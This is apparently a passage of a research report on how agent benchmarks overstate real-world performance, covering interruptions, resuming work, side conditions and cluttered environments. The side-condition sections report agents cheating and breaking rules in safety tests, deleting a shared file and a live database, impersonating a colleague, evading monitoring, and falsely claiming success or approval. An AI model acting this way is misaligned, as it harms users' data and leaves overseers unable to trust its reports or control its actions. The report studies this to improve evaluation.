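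In ClawArena, agents usually coped with updates that added to what they knew. They failed more often when an update changed the meaning of earlier evidence, for instance by showing that someone had received only part of the money owed to them. The number of updates mattered less. In InterruptBench, by contrast, Opus handled corrections about as well as additions, perhaps because the user says outright that the request was wrong. An agent in ClawArena has to work out for itself that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

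Ji and colleagues base that finding on ten case studies. The benchmark's main scores, which range from 54% to 78% across 15 models using the same scaffold, are of little use for measuring the effect of changing evidence. Only 45 of the 337 rounds contain an update, the main results don't report those rounds separately, and no agent receives all the evidence at the start.

### Switching between unfinished tasks

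Few tests require agents to leave a job and return to it, and most of them date from 2026. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison. It uses 200 programming tasks from 19 open-source projects and divides each task into several requests, much as a reviewer might ask for one change after another.

In the uninterrupted run, the agent receives these requests one after another. In the switched run, it receives the same requests in the same order, but works on four other unfinished tasks in between. A typical switched run contains 22 requests and returns to the main task three times. Each task has its own copy of the code, so the other work can't overwrite the agent's progress, and hidden tests score only the main task.

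| Agent's model | Uninterrupted | Switched | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 | 22% |
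| Average | 45.7% | 34.2% | 11.5 | 25% |

The average relative loss is about the same as the loss from faulty instructions, notes and tools in AgentPerturb. If half of a company's programming sessions involved this much switching and were otherwise like these tasks, the score without interruptions would be about six points too high. A company relying on that score would also choose the wrong agent, since Claude Opus 5 did best without interruptions and GLM-5.3 did best with them.

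Agents sometimes confused the requirements of different tasks or forgot what they still had to do. When it was time to submit the main repair, one agent planned to include the changes from all the other tasks. Chang and colleagues then added software that selects the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task and keeps a short summary of its progress. With this software, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 47.0% of the switched tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 48.5%, within a percentage point of their uninterrupted scores. Both models could evidently do the work but had trouble keeping track of it in a long, mixed conversation. So a company may be able to avoid much of the loss by changing the scaffold, without waiting for a better model.

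Some of the loss may come from the longer conversation rather than the switching. Agents processed 4.5 to 11 times as much text in the switched sessions, and Zhao's arithmetic tests showed that a longer prompt alone can cause errors. A run with one long block of other work before the main task would help separate the two effects.

Chang and colleagues also chose the 200 tasks partly on the basis of earlier results, so the loss might be smaller on an ordinary selection of tasks. Each agent attempted each version only once, so each agent's loss is uncertain, but all seven did worse.

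Interruptions from a distant part of the same project appeared to do more harm than those involving neighbouring files, with average losses of 14.9 and 8.1 points respectively. Every agent lost more on the distant ones, but the two groups contained different main tasks, which could also explain the gap. If distance does matter, a colleague's request for an invoice might be more disruptive still, because it has even less to do with the sales summary.

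### Remembering to do something later

An agent that sets a job aside has to pick it up again at the right moment. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between keeping an intention, recognising that it is due and acting on it. An agent could have the intention in its notes and still fail to act on it in time.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a psychological test for people. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of 81 postponed tasks is due. It might have to take medicine at 21:00 or book an appointment when a place becomes free. Some tasks are later cancelled or rescheduled, and some depend on news the agent sees only if it checks a particular source.

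The score penalises both missed tasks and tasks done at the wrong time:

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed tasks)

An agent that did six of ten tasks on time and took four wrong actions would score 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The best of eight setups let the agent turn on regular reminders to check for news, and it scored 65.1%. An agent with a running to-do list scored 62.8% and took fewer wrong actions.

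Agents were especially bad at checking for new information. In any setup, they carried out at most 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a source other than the clock, and that was with an automatic reminder every 30 simulated minutes. The frequent reminders also led them to do many things that weren't due. Liu and Gabriel's results show that agents find postponed tasks hard, but not how much the distraction of everyday activities contributes, because every run included those activities.

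*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner, in a simulated company. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A test in which the right colleague always answers immediately would probably not reveal that an agent can wait indefinitely without checking why no one has replied.

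### Stopping and resuming

An agent may lose the saved record of its work, the record may become too long, or a different model may take over. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a Qwen model at 181 points during 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A successor then continued from the same files, with or without information about the earlier work. When the successor was the same Qwen model, it resembled an agent that had kept its files but lost its memory.

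| What the Qwen successor received | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and the full record | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and a summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and notes under fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 |

Without a record, the successor spent much of its effort finding out what had already happened. Notes also saved effort for two other successor models, so that benefit is well established. It is less certain that notes made the successor more likely to succeed, and for Qwen the improvement from either kind of notes could be chance. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that structured information helped most of the six models it tested continue another agent's work.

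The table's success rates are higher than they would be for unfinished work alone, because at 61 of the 181 stopping points the code was already correct and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where the successor mainly had to finish the repair, the three successor models succeeded 14% to 24% of the time with the files alone, and 24% to 28% with the most helpful kind of record. KC and Budathoki compare different ways of resuming, so their results measure how much a good record helps but not how much stopping hurts performance.

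Resuming is riskier when the agent has already done something it can't undo. *Do Not Restart* (2026) points out that a successor has to preserve the finished steps and complete only what remains. For example, if an agent stops just after paying an invoice, its successor must not pay it again. Ordinary software can attach a label to each payment so that the bank ignores duplicates. But an agent rewrites its request each time, so if the label depends on the wording, the second request may get a different label. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restored agents can repeat payments.

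Restoring an earlier saved state doesn't always help either. In the same study, an AI model examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

KC and Budathoki kept the files unchanged while the work was stopped. In an office, the finance team might correct the sales file overnight. An agent that reloaded its complete work record the next morning would then resume with the old totals.

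## Do agents keep to conditions that the main score does not count?

Faulty files and interruptions can make an agent fail the focal task, but an agent that ignores side conditions can complete it with full marks and still leave work that nobody can use. When coding agents released in 2024 and 2025 wrote repairs that passed a benchmark's tests, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The best current agents seldom break rules to reach a goal, but some others did so in more than half of their runs in a recent safety test.

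### Kinds of side condition

The quarterly sales summary has several side conditions, some stated and others assumed. A grader that checks only the totals in summary.csv misses most of them.

| Condition | Stated or assumed? | Does the grader score it? | Does it conflict with the main goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the result in the folder "reports" | Stated | Yes | No |
| Keep customers' names out of the board paper | Stated | No | No |
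| Don't destroy last quarter's summary | Assumed | No | Only if both files have the same name |
| Don't use a colleague's password to open the corrected sales file | Assumed | No | Yes |

An agent may break an assumed condition because it overlooked the condition. If a condition conflicts with the main goal, an agent can also be aware of the condition and still do better on that goal by breaking it. When the grader doesn't score a condition, testers have to read the transcript to find out whether the agent broke it.

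In the benchmark version of the job, the "reports" folder is empty. Suppose that in the office it already holds last quarter's summary, also called summary.csv. An agent that follows the instruction literally will save the new file over the old one. The grader opens the file, finds the right totals and gives full marks. But the spreadsheets that use last quarter's summary now show the new quarter's sales as last quarter's, without any error message.

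A more careful agent would save its work as summary_q3.csv and tell the manager why. But the grader would open summary.csv, find last quarter's totals and mark the attempt as a failure. So a score that ignores a side condition can rank the worse agent higher.

### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR published a small study of how much this matters in real software work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task and had written tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points).

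METR's staff then took one run from each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge the code into its shared program without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge as it stood.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
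| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. Its code did exactly what the human version did, but it had too few tests, inadequate documentation and formatting errors. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four submissions that passed their tests and 42 minutes for all 15. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task, so fixing a submission that passed would take about a third as long as the original work.

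The agent missed some of these conditions even when its instructions covered them. The instructions included running the project's formatting checks, yet 11 of the 15 submissions had formatting faults. Documentation, which the instructions did not ask for, was inadequate in 11 of the 13 submissions that needed it.

Each fault may be quick to fix, but a submission has to avoid all of them. If an agent met each of five conditions 90% of the time, independently, it would meet all five 59% of the time. An agent that scored 80% on the benchmark would then produce usable work in 47% of its attempts.

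The study is weak evidence about how often passing code is unusable, because only four submissions passed. If half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial software. The agent also dates from early 2025, so we can infer little about current agents from its success rate.

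### What maintainers would accept

METR's follow-up, from March 2026, was much larger. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them who had written each repair.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although all of them had been good enough for the project at the time. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

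Even after this adjustment, the agents scored 24 points lower on average when maintainers judged their work than when automatic tests did, compared with 35 points lower without it. The time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these tasks fell from about 50 minutes to about eight, though both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

Side conditions account for only part of the 24-point gap. The maintainers rejected some repairs for violating side conditions, either through poor code quality or by breaking something else in the program. But they rejected others because the repair hadn't solved the reported problem, so the tests had scored the focal task wrongly. On the other hand, the gap would probably have been larger under a project's normal rules, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study.

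The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer whose code is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. So the gap is a good estimate of what a company would have got by merging 2025 agents' work without review, but not of what those agents could have done with a reviewer's help. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than benchmark scores.

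### Rules that affect the score

τ-bench shows how a benchmark can score some side conditions without listing them one by one. The airline's policy, for example, bans changes to the cheapest kind of ticket. After the conversation, the grader compares the whole database with the one correct final version. It also checks that the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed. The agent has to pass both checks.

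Suppose a customer asks to move a flight on a ticket that can't be changed. The database should end up unchanged, so an agent that gives in and moves the flight fails. An agent would also fail if it accidentally cancelled somebody else's booking, even though no rule mentions that booking.

Rules about procedure are harder to score in this way, so an agent can skip asking the customer to confirm a return and still pass. It can also pass without checking the customer's identity if the simulated customer is always who they claim to be. In a real shop, skipping that check would make no difference with honest customers, but it would expose the shop to fraud.

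### When breaking a rule helps

METR's agent could have met most of the conditions it missed and still reached its goal, for example by writing the documentation as well as passing the tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tests agents when the conditions conflict with the goal. Each scenario is a multi-step job in which the agent's performance depends on a key performance indicator, a number managers use to judge work. Ethical, legal or safety constraints make a good number harder to reach.

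Each scenario has two versions. In the "mandated" version of the sales example, the instructions might require the report to show the northern region meeting its target. In the "incentivized" version, the agent would learn only that its own rating depends on the region's result. An agent that invents sales in the mandated version may be obeying a bad order, but one that does so in the incentivized version has chosen to cheat under pressure.

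Li also found that models that broke a constraint sometimes judged their own conduct unethical when they reviewed it afterwards. Those agents could evidently recognise the violation, so a clearer explanation of the rule might not have helped. However, asking a model about ethics directs its attention there, and the original task did not. Buehler and colleagues found a similar difference between people planning a task and people judging someone else's plan.

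The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the same kind of conflict in its cybersecurity tests. The agent has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit where it may look and what it may attack. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report, says that five models tried to break those limits in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4, 67 of 475 runs). Agents searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for leaked answers.

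The institute's staff checked the runs by hand so that cheating didn't affect the scores they published. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating, so asking them would not have been enough.

In one run, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The agent kept trying to complete it, and wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alarm but did no damage. The case suggests that faults can make agents more likely to break side conditions, because an agent whose permitted route is blocked has more reason to try a forbidden one. If that is common, tests without faults will overstate how well agents keep to such conditions in an office where things break.

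### Gray Swan's tracker

Current models differ far more than those five did. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds the results for the models at the bottom.

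| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams used to build software. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed, and finished without reporting this. A grader that only measured free space would have given the agent full marks.

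When cheating is this common, a success rate can be hard to interpret. If an agent passes 80% of its runs and cheats in 50%, its honest successes could make up anywhere from 30% of all runs, if every cheat worked, to 50%, if it passed every run in which it didn't cheat.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance, but the order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same company also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Rabanser and colleagues also found that newer models broke rules less often.

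These percentages aren't estimates of how often agents break rules at work. Gray Swan presumably wrote each scenario to contain an opportunity to cheat, which many real jobs lack. Its definition of cheating also includes tampering with the scorer, which is impossible in a job that has no scorer. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### The Replit database

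The best-known case of an agent breaking a stated condition happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, which turned out to be false.

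Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. An agent working on a development database then can't delete customers' records, even if it ignores its instructions.

The case shows that an agent of that time could disobey a clear, repeated instruction. We can't infer a failure rate from it, because nobody knows how many other agents Replit's users told to leave a database alone, or how many of those agents obeyed.

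Collections of cases also don't show how often agents misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against the user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified complaints from public posts, and an AI model classed 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions. That is a share of complaints, not of all agent runs, and people are much more likely to post when an agent deletes a database than when it leaves one intact.

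Researchers examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A developer who ran ten sessions a week would encounter a severe misrepresentation about once every five weeks, if those sessions were like the ones studied.

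### Can the grader count the conditions?

Benchmark designers could add many of the missing conditions to the grader. A program can check that last quarter's summary is unchanged, search the board paper for customers' names and record which passwords the agent used. It can also run a project's formatting checks, which would have caught one of the common faults reported in METR's 2025 study.

It is much harder to write a program that decides whether documentation is clear or code will be easy to maintain. A person or an AI model has to judge these qualities, and judges disagree. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human repairs that their own projects had once accepted. Even an agent as good as those human developers would therefore score only about 68% on a benchmark graded by one maintainer.

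Extra checks can also reject good work, as some of SWE-bench's tests did. OpenAI says this happened because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution. Small errors add up when there are many checks. If each of ten checks independently rejected 2% of good work, about 18% of good work would fail at least one.

It seems unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. But if the designer adds the rule to the instructions, the task measures whether the agent follows the rule when told, not whether it would have thought of it. The manager who asked for the sales summary didn't write "do not overwrite last quarter's file", because a sensible employee wouldn't need telling. A fair compromise is to leave a rule out of the instructions only if nearly every competent person would follow it unprompted, which designers can check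 by giving the task to some people first.

Agents may also treat a published list of checks as the whole job. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents who could see it cheated.

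No designer can list every condition in advance, but comparing everything before and after the run, as τ-bench does with its database, catches damage nobody predicted. This works well when only one final state is correct. In an office, an agent may have good reasons to create a folder or rename a file, so someone has to decide which unexpected changes matter. The comparison also misses actions that don't change any files, such as reading a confidential salary list.

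Reading transcripts can reveal some of these violations. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, encourages evaluators to use software that searches transcripts for cheating. When NIST searched past benchmark runs this way, people confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported, but it warns that the software may have missed others. Reviewers are also most likely to notice the kinds of violation they expect.

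Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants cheats in the tasks that a program can reliably detect. The agent's instructions can warn it about the planted cheat, say only a little about it or not mention it. The last version tests whether an agent behaves well when nobody has anticipated the cheat. If the agent doesn't use the cheat in that version, there is some reason to trust it to follow unwritten rules, provided that it hasn't recognised the cheat as a test.

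## How much better do agents do when the environment is prepared for the task?

In a controlled comparison from September 2026, agents met about 77% of a job's requirements when an expert had picked out the files they needed, and 68% when they had to find those files among everything an employee could see. They did worse mainly because they never opened some of the files they needed. A 2025 analysis by METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, though they had improved about as fast on those as on tidier ones.

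A benchmark designer would normally supply only the right version of the sales file for the quarterly sales summary. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the expert who wrote each task also chose the files that agents receive.

### A company built before its tasks

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) recreated a pharmaceutical company, which they call PharmaCo, from records donated by a real one. They rewrote the records so that nothing matched a real product or person. The files existed before any of the tasks, and what an agent could see depended on the date and on which employee's job it was doing. An employee in manufacturing science and quality control could see 775 files, few of which mattered for any one task.

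The experiment went like this:

1. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, turned real events from the company's history into tasks and agreed on a set of eight. One was an audit of a supplier's change, and another an assessment of a product's shelf life.
2. Each expert separately chose the files for every task. They could pick existing files but not summarise, rename or rearrange them. They chose a median of nine.
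3. Three agents did each task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, making 192 runs.
4. A grader marked the results against 72 criteria, which asked whether the content was ready for someone to sign off. The grader was mostly an AI model that didn't know which files the agent had received.

The tasks, time limits and agents' settings were the same in both conditions. Experts rechecked 240 of the marks by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

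| | Expert's selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the evidence it needed | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when the agent had read that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |
| Tool calls before first reading the evidence needed | 7.8 | 12.1 |

The difference in criteria passed is 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The interval is also approximate because it is based on only eight tasks.

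The 8.7-point loss is about 11% of the score with selected files, roughly half the average loss from faulty instructions in AgentPerturb or from task switching in Switch-SWE. But every job in a company takes place among all the company's files, while only some jobs contain a faulty instruction or an interruption. If a company's work were like these eight tasks, a score from the prepared environment would be too high by the full 8.7 points.

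The tasks had nine criteria on average, and a manager may need a document to meet all of them. If each criterion passed or failed independently, a document would meet all nine about 9% of the time with selected files and 3% of the time without. Criteria in the same document probably tend to pass or fail together, so both figures are likely too low, but the relative loss could still be much larger than 11%.

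### Failing to find and failing to use

An agent can get the sales summary wrong because it fails to find the information it needs, such as when it never opens the version that finance corrected. It can also open that version but use it incorrectly, for example by leaving out a region.

Hua and Lian separated the two by checking which files each agent had read. Seeing a file's name in a list didn't count, and the agent had to read every source in at least one set that was sufficient for the criterion. The score then has two parts:

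share passed = a·s + (1 − a)·u

Here a is the share of criteria for which the agent read the evidence, s is its pass rate on those criteria, and u is its pass rate on the rest. In PharmaCo, u was about 23% because agents sometimes reached a correct answer without reading the evidence.

When all the files were visible, agents found the evidence 72.9% of the time in the raw counts and passed 84.2% of the time when they had found it. Including passes without the evidence, their overall pass rate was 67.7%. If they had found the evidence 90.4% of the time, as they did with the files experts selected, and the pass rates with and without it had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 78.4%. Agents actually scored 76.9% with the selected files, so the difference in finding evidence is enough to account for the whole gap between 67.7% and 76.9%.

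That calculation assumes that the criteria whose evidence was hard to find were no harder to pass once the agent had found it, but they may have been. Suppose agents with selected files passed only 60% of the additional criteria for which they found evidence. They would then have passed about 88% of the others, four points more than agents that had to search. The extra files would then have done some harm even to agents that found what they needed, and the almost equal pass rates in the table would not show it.

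Still, the extra files seem to have done little harm of that kind. In AgentPerturb, by contrast, irrelevant text inserted by experimenters lowered scores. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent has to read text added to its request but can leave an irrelevant file unopened.

The environment also changes what a developer would learn from the failures. The agent had read the necessary evidence in about two thirds of its failures with selected files, but in only about one third with everything visible. A developer who tested only with selected files would probably work on how agents reason about documents, even though failing to find the documents hurt these agents more.

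The agents could have searched for longer, since Hua and Lian set no limit on tool calls and only three of 205 attempts ran out of time. But the agents read an average of 29 files and records per run, including repeats, which is less than 4% of the 775 available. They presumably stopped because they thought they had read enough. Even when they had only about nine files to choose from, they missed the evidence for nearly a tenth of the criteria.

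METR saw similar behaviour in older models. In one task, the instructions said that a local document explained how to use an interface. Kwa and colleagues report that agents typically guessed the commands first and read the document only after getting an error. They also examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and judged that the model gave up too early in half of them, often by submitting an answer before looking at all the relevant information.

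### Which tasks and agents lost most?

Agents scored lower with everything visible on seven of the eight tasks.

| Task | Criteria passed, selected files → everything | Evidence read, selected files → everything |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-change audit | 86.5% → 59.4% | 92.6% → 57.4% |
| Records integrity | 84.3% → 66.7% | 92.4% → 73.8% |
| Authority response | 78.0% → 66.7% | 95.8% → 71.0% |
| Stability update | 74.2% → 64.4% | 88.5% → 76.2% |
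| Qualification sweep | 81.7% → 75.0% | 93.2% → 72.9% |
| Overwrap position | 73.5% → 68.9% | 92.2% → 76.0% |
| Shelf-life assessment | 73.3% → 70.0% | 88.1% → 77.6% |
| Validation defence | 65.7% → 78.7% | 78.5% → 78.5% |

The supplier audit had the largest drops in both evidence read and score. Leaving it out would reduce the average difference to 6.4 points, and leaving out validation defence instead would raise it to 11.8.

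In validation defence, agents did 13 points better with everything visible than with only the files experts had selected, although they found the listed evidence equally often. When they had found it, they passed 92.9% of the criteria with everything visible and 78.6% with selected files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that agents needed to understand the evidence. If so, some apparent clutter in an office is useful background, and a benchmark that removes it can make agents look worse than they would be at work.

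The three agents kept the same order in both conditions, but the gaps between them changed.

| Agent | Criteria passed, selected files → everything | Fall in criteria passed, in points | Fall in evidence read, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% → 79.5% | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% → 65.3% | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% → 59.7% | 6.9 | 22.3 |

Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 7.7 points on selected files and by 14.2 points with everything visible. Hua and Lian attribute the larger lead mostly to Claude being better at finding evidence, but that is probably only part of the reason. Grok's access to evidence fell by about five points more than Claude's, which at the average pass rates would account for around three of the 6.5 points added to the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the most additional evidence, but its score fell only a little. So missed evidence explains the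 average loss better than it explains the differences between agents.

### Does it matter who picks the files?

When two experts prepared environments for the same tasks, the pass rates differed by 6.6 points on average, and by 1.2 to 13.3 points on individual tasks. Hua and Lian treat this as evidence that scores depend on who builds the environment, and point out that the average difference is a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents.

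However, most or all of that difference could be luck. In three of the tasks, both experts chose exactly the same files. In one of these, the shelf-life assessment, agents passed 67% of the criteria with the first expert's selection and 80% with the second's. That is the largest difference in the study, and the choice of files can't have caused it.

A rough calculation also suggests that the 6.6-point difference between experts could be due to chance. Each expert's selection received between 30 and 84 marks per task. If every mark were an independent draw with a 77% chance of passing, chance alone would produce an average difference of about seven points. The marks weren't independent, so this is only a guide. Neither expert built easier environments overall, since agents gained 9.1 points from one expert's selections and 8.2 from the other's.

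A mistake that the researchers corrected is better evidence of the builder's influence. The second expert's original selection for the authority response left out an excerpt that all 14 criteria needed. A check before the runs caught this, and the expert added the file, along with one missing from another selection. The omissions may have occurred because merging the two experts' versions of the tasks had changed the tasks slightly. Without the check, agents would have had little chance on a task that was possible in the full company.

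### What PharmaCo still leaves out

PharmaCo was more orderly than many offices. Two reviewers confirmed that the employee could see enough evidence for each criterion, and the researchers filled the one gap the reviewers found. In a real company, the necessary file may be in a colleague's private folder, or nobody may have written it. Nobody changed a file or messaged the agent during a run. The 8.7-point difference therefore mainly shows how much having to search lowers scores when there are no interruptions or missing records.

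On the other hand, each agent started out unfamiliar with the workplace. A longtime employee would know where to look, and an agent that kept notes from earlier jobs might too. Hua and Lian compared agents only with other agents, so it is unclear how much worse a new employee would do if they had to search the same 775 files.

The results also come from a single company, in an industry with many long documents. The experiment cost about $18,000, mostly for the experts' time, and the budget didn't cover a second company.

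### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues used "messiness" to mean more than clutter. They listed 16 features that tend to make real tasks harder than benchmark tasks, and two contractors and a researcher marked which ones each task had. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The next table applies some of the feature definitions to the office version of the sales summary.

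| Feature | When a task has it | Does the office sales summary have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from real work and nobody has simplified it | Yes |
| Information seeking | The agent must gather facts it couldn't be expected to know | Yes, such as which file finance trusts |
| Dynamic environment | Important things change even if the agent does nothing | Yes, the board changes its request |
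| No provided verification | The agent has no ready way to check its answer during the work | Yes |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program alone doesn't decide the result | Yes, the manager reads the summary |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage to their result in the first half of the work | Perhaps, by overwriting a file |
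| Exploited weaknesses | Opponents take advantage of the agent's mistakes | No |

The office job would score five or six, while the benchmark version would score about one because the agent still has no ready way to check its totals.

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so METR had no test results for tasks that messy.

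Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so a simple comparison of success rates would mix the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues therefore predicted each task's success rate from its length and subtracted the prediction from the actual rate. They call the difference the excess success rate. If agents completed 45% of attempts at a task whose length predicted 60%, the excess would be −15 percentage points.

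They then fitted a straight line to these differences. Its slope was −0.081, so each additional messiness point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. For example, if a task of average messiness had a predicted success rate of 60%, a task of the same length with two more messy features would have a predicted rate of about 44%.

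Kwa and colleagues write this as "8.1%", but it is better read as percentage points, because their plot of messiness uses the plain difference between the actual and predicted rates. Elsewhere, they divide that difference by the predicted rate. On that definition, a task with a predicted rate of 50% would lose only about four points for each messy feature.

The linear trend also can't continue indefinitely. A task with 15 messy features has 11.8 more than the average, and at 8.1 points per feature that predicts a drop of about 96 points. Agents' success rates on most tasks are too low to fall that far. Within METR's range, messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success, so other factors explained much of what made a task unusually hard or easy for agents.

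There are two reasons to think the slope exaggerates the harm from messiness. First, Kwa and colleagues chose features partly because they expected the models of the time to struggle with them, and they warn that this may make the relationship look too strong, especially for models released much later. Second, the human times are inaccurate. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about three times a task's true length. Adjusting for an inaccurate length removes only part of the effect of length, and because messier tasks are longer, some of the rest is wrongly attributed to messiness.

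### Disorder that helped an agent

Kwa and colleagues also made one task messier. The agent had to find a fact in a collection of papers, and in the original version it was told the answer was in "the AR report". In the messier version, folders had random numbers for names, files had names like "final" or "my_file", and the question no longer mentioned a report.

People took 53 minutes on the messier version, compared with 24 on the original. But o1 did better on the messier version, succeeding in 50% of runs, compared with 34% on the original. In the original, it often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. In the messier version, without that clue, it searched more widely.

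The experiment covers one task and about a hundred runs, so the improvement could be luck. It also changed both the question and the file names, and the failed search suggests that the question mattered more. Still, it shows that disorder that doubles a person's working time doesn't necessarily make a task harder for an agent, so someone who judges a workplace by how confusing it looks to people may misjudge how well agents will do there.

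### What does messiness do to forecasts?

Agents improved at similar rates on tidier and messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both groups. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off.

This matters for forecasts because a fixed disadvantage delays them much less than slower growth does. If an agent's time horizon is h, the target is H and horizons double every D days, the wait is:

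wait = D · log₂(H ÷ h)

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, agents progress from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one of 167 hours, or one working month. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If messiness halved the horizon, agents would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. But if messiness made each doubling take twice as long, it would add 4.8 years.

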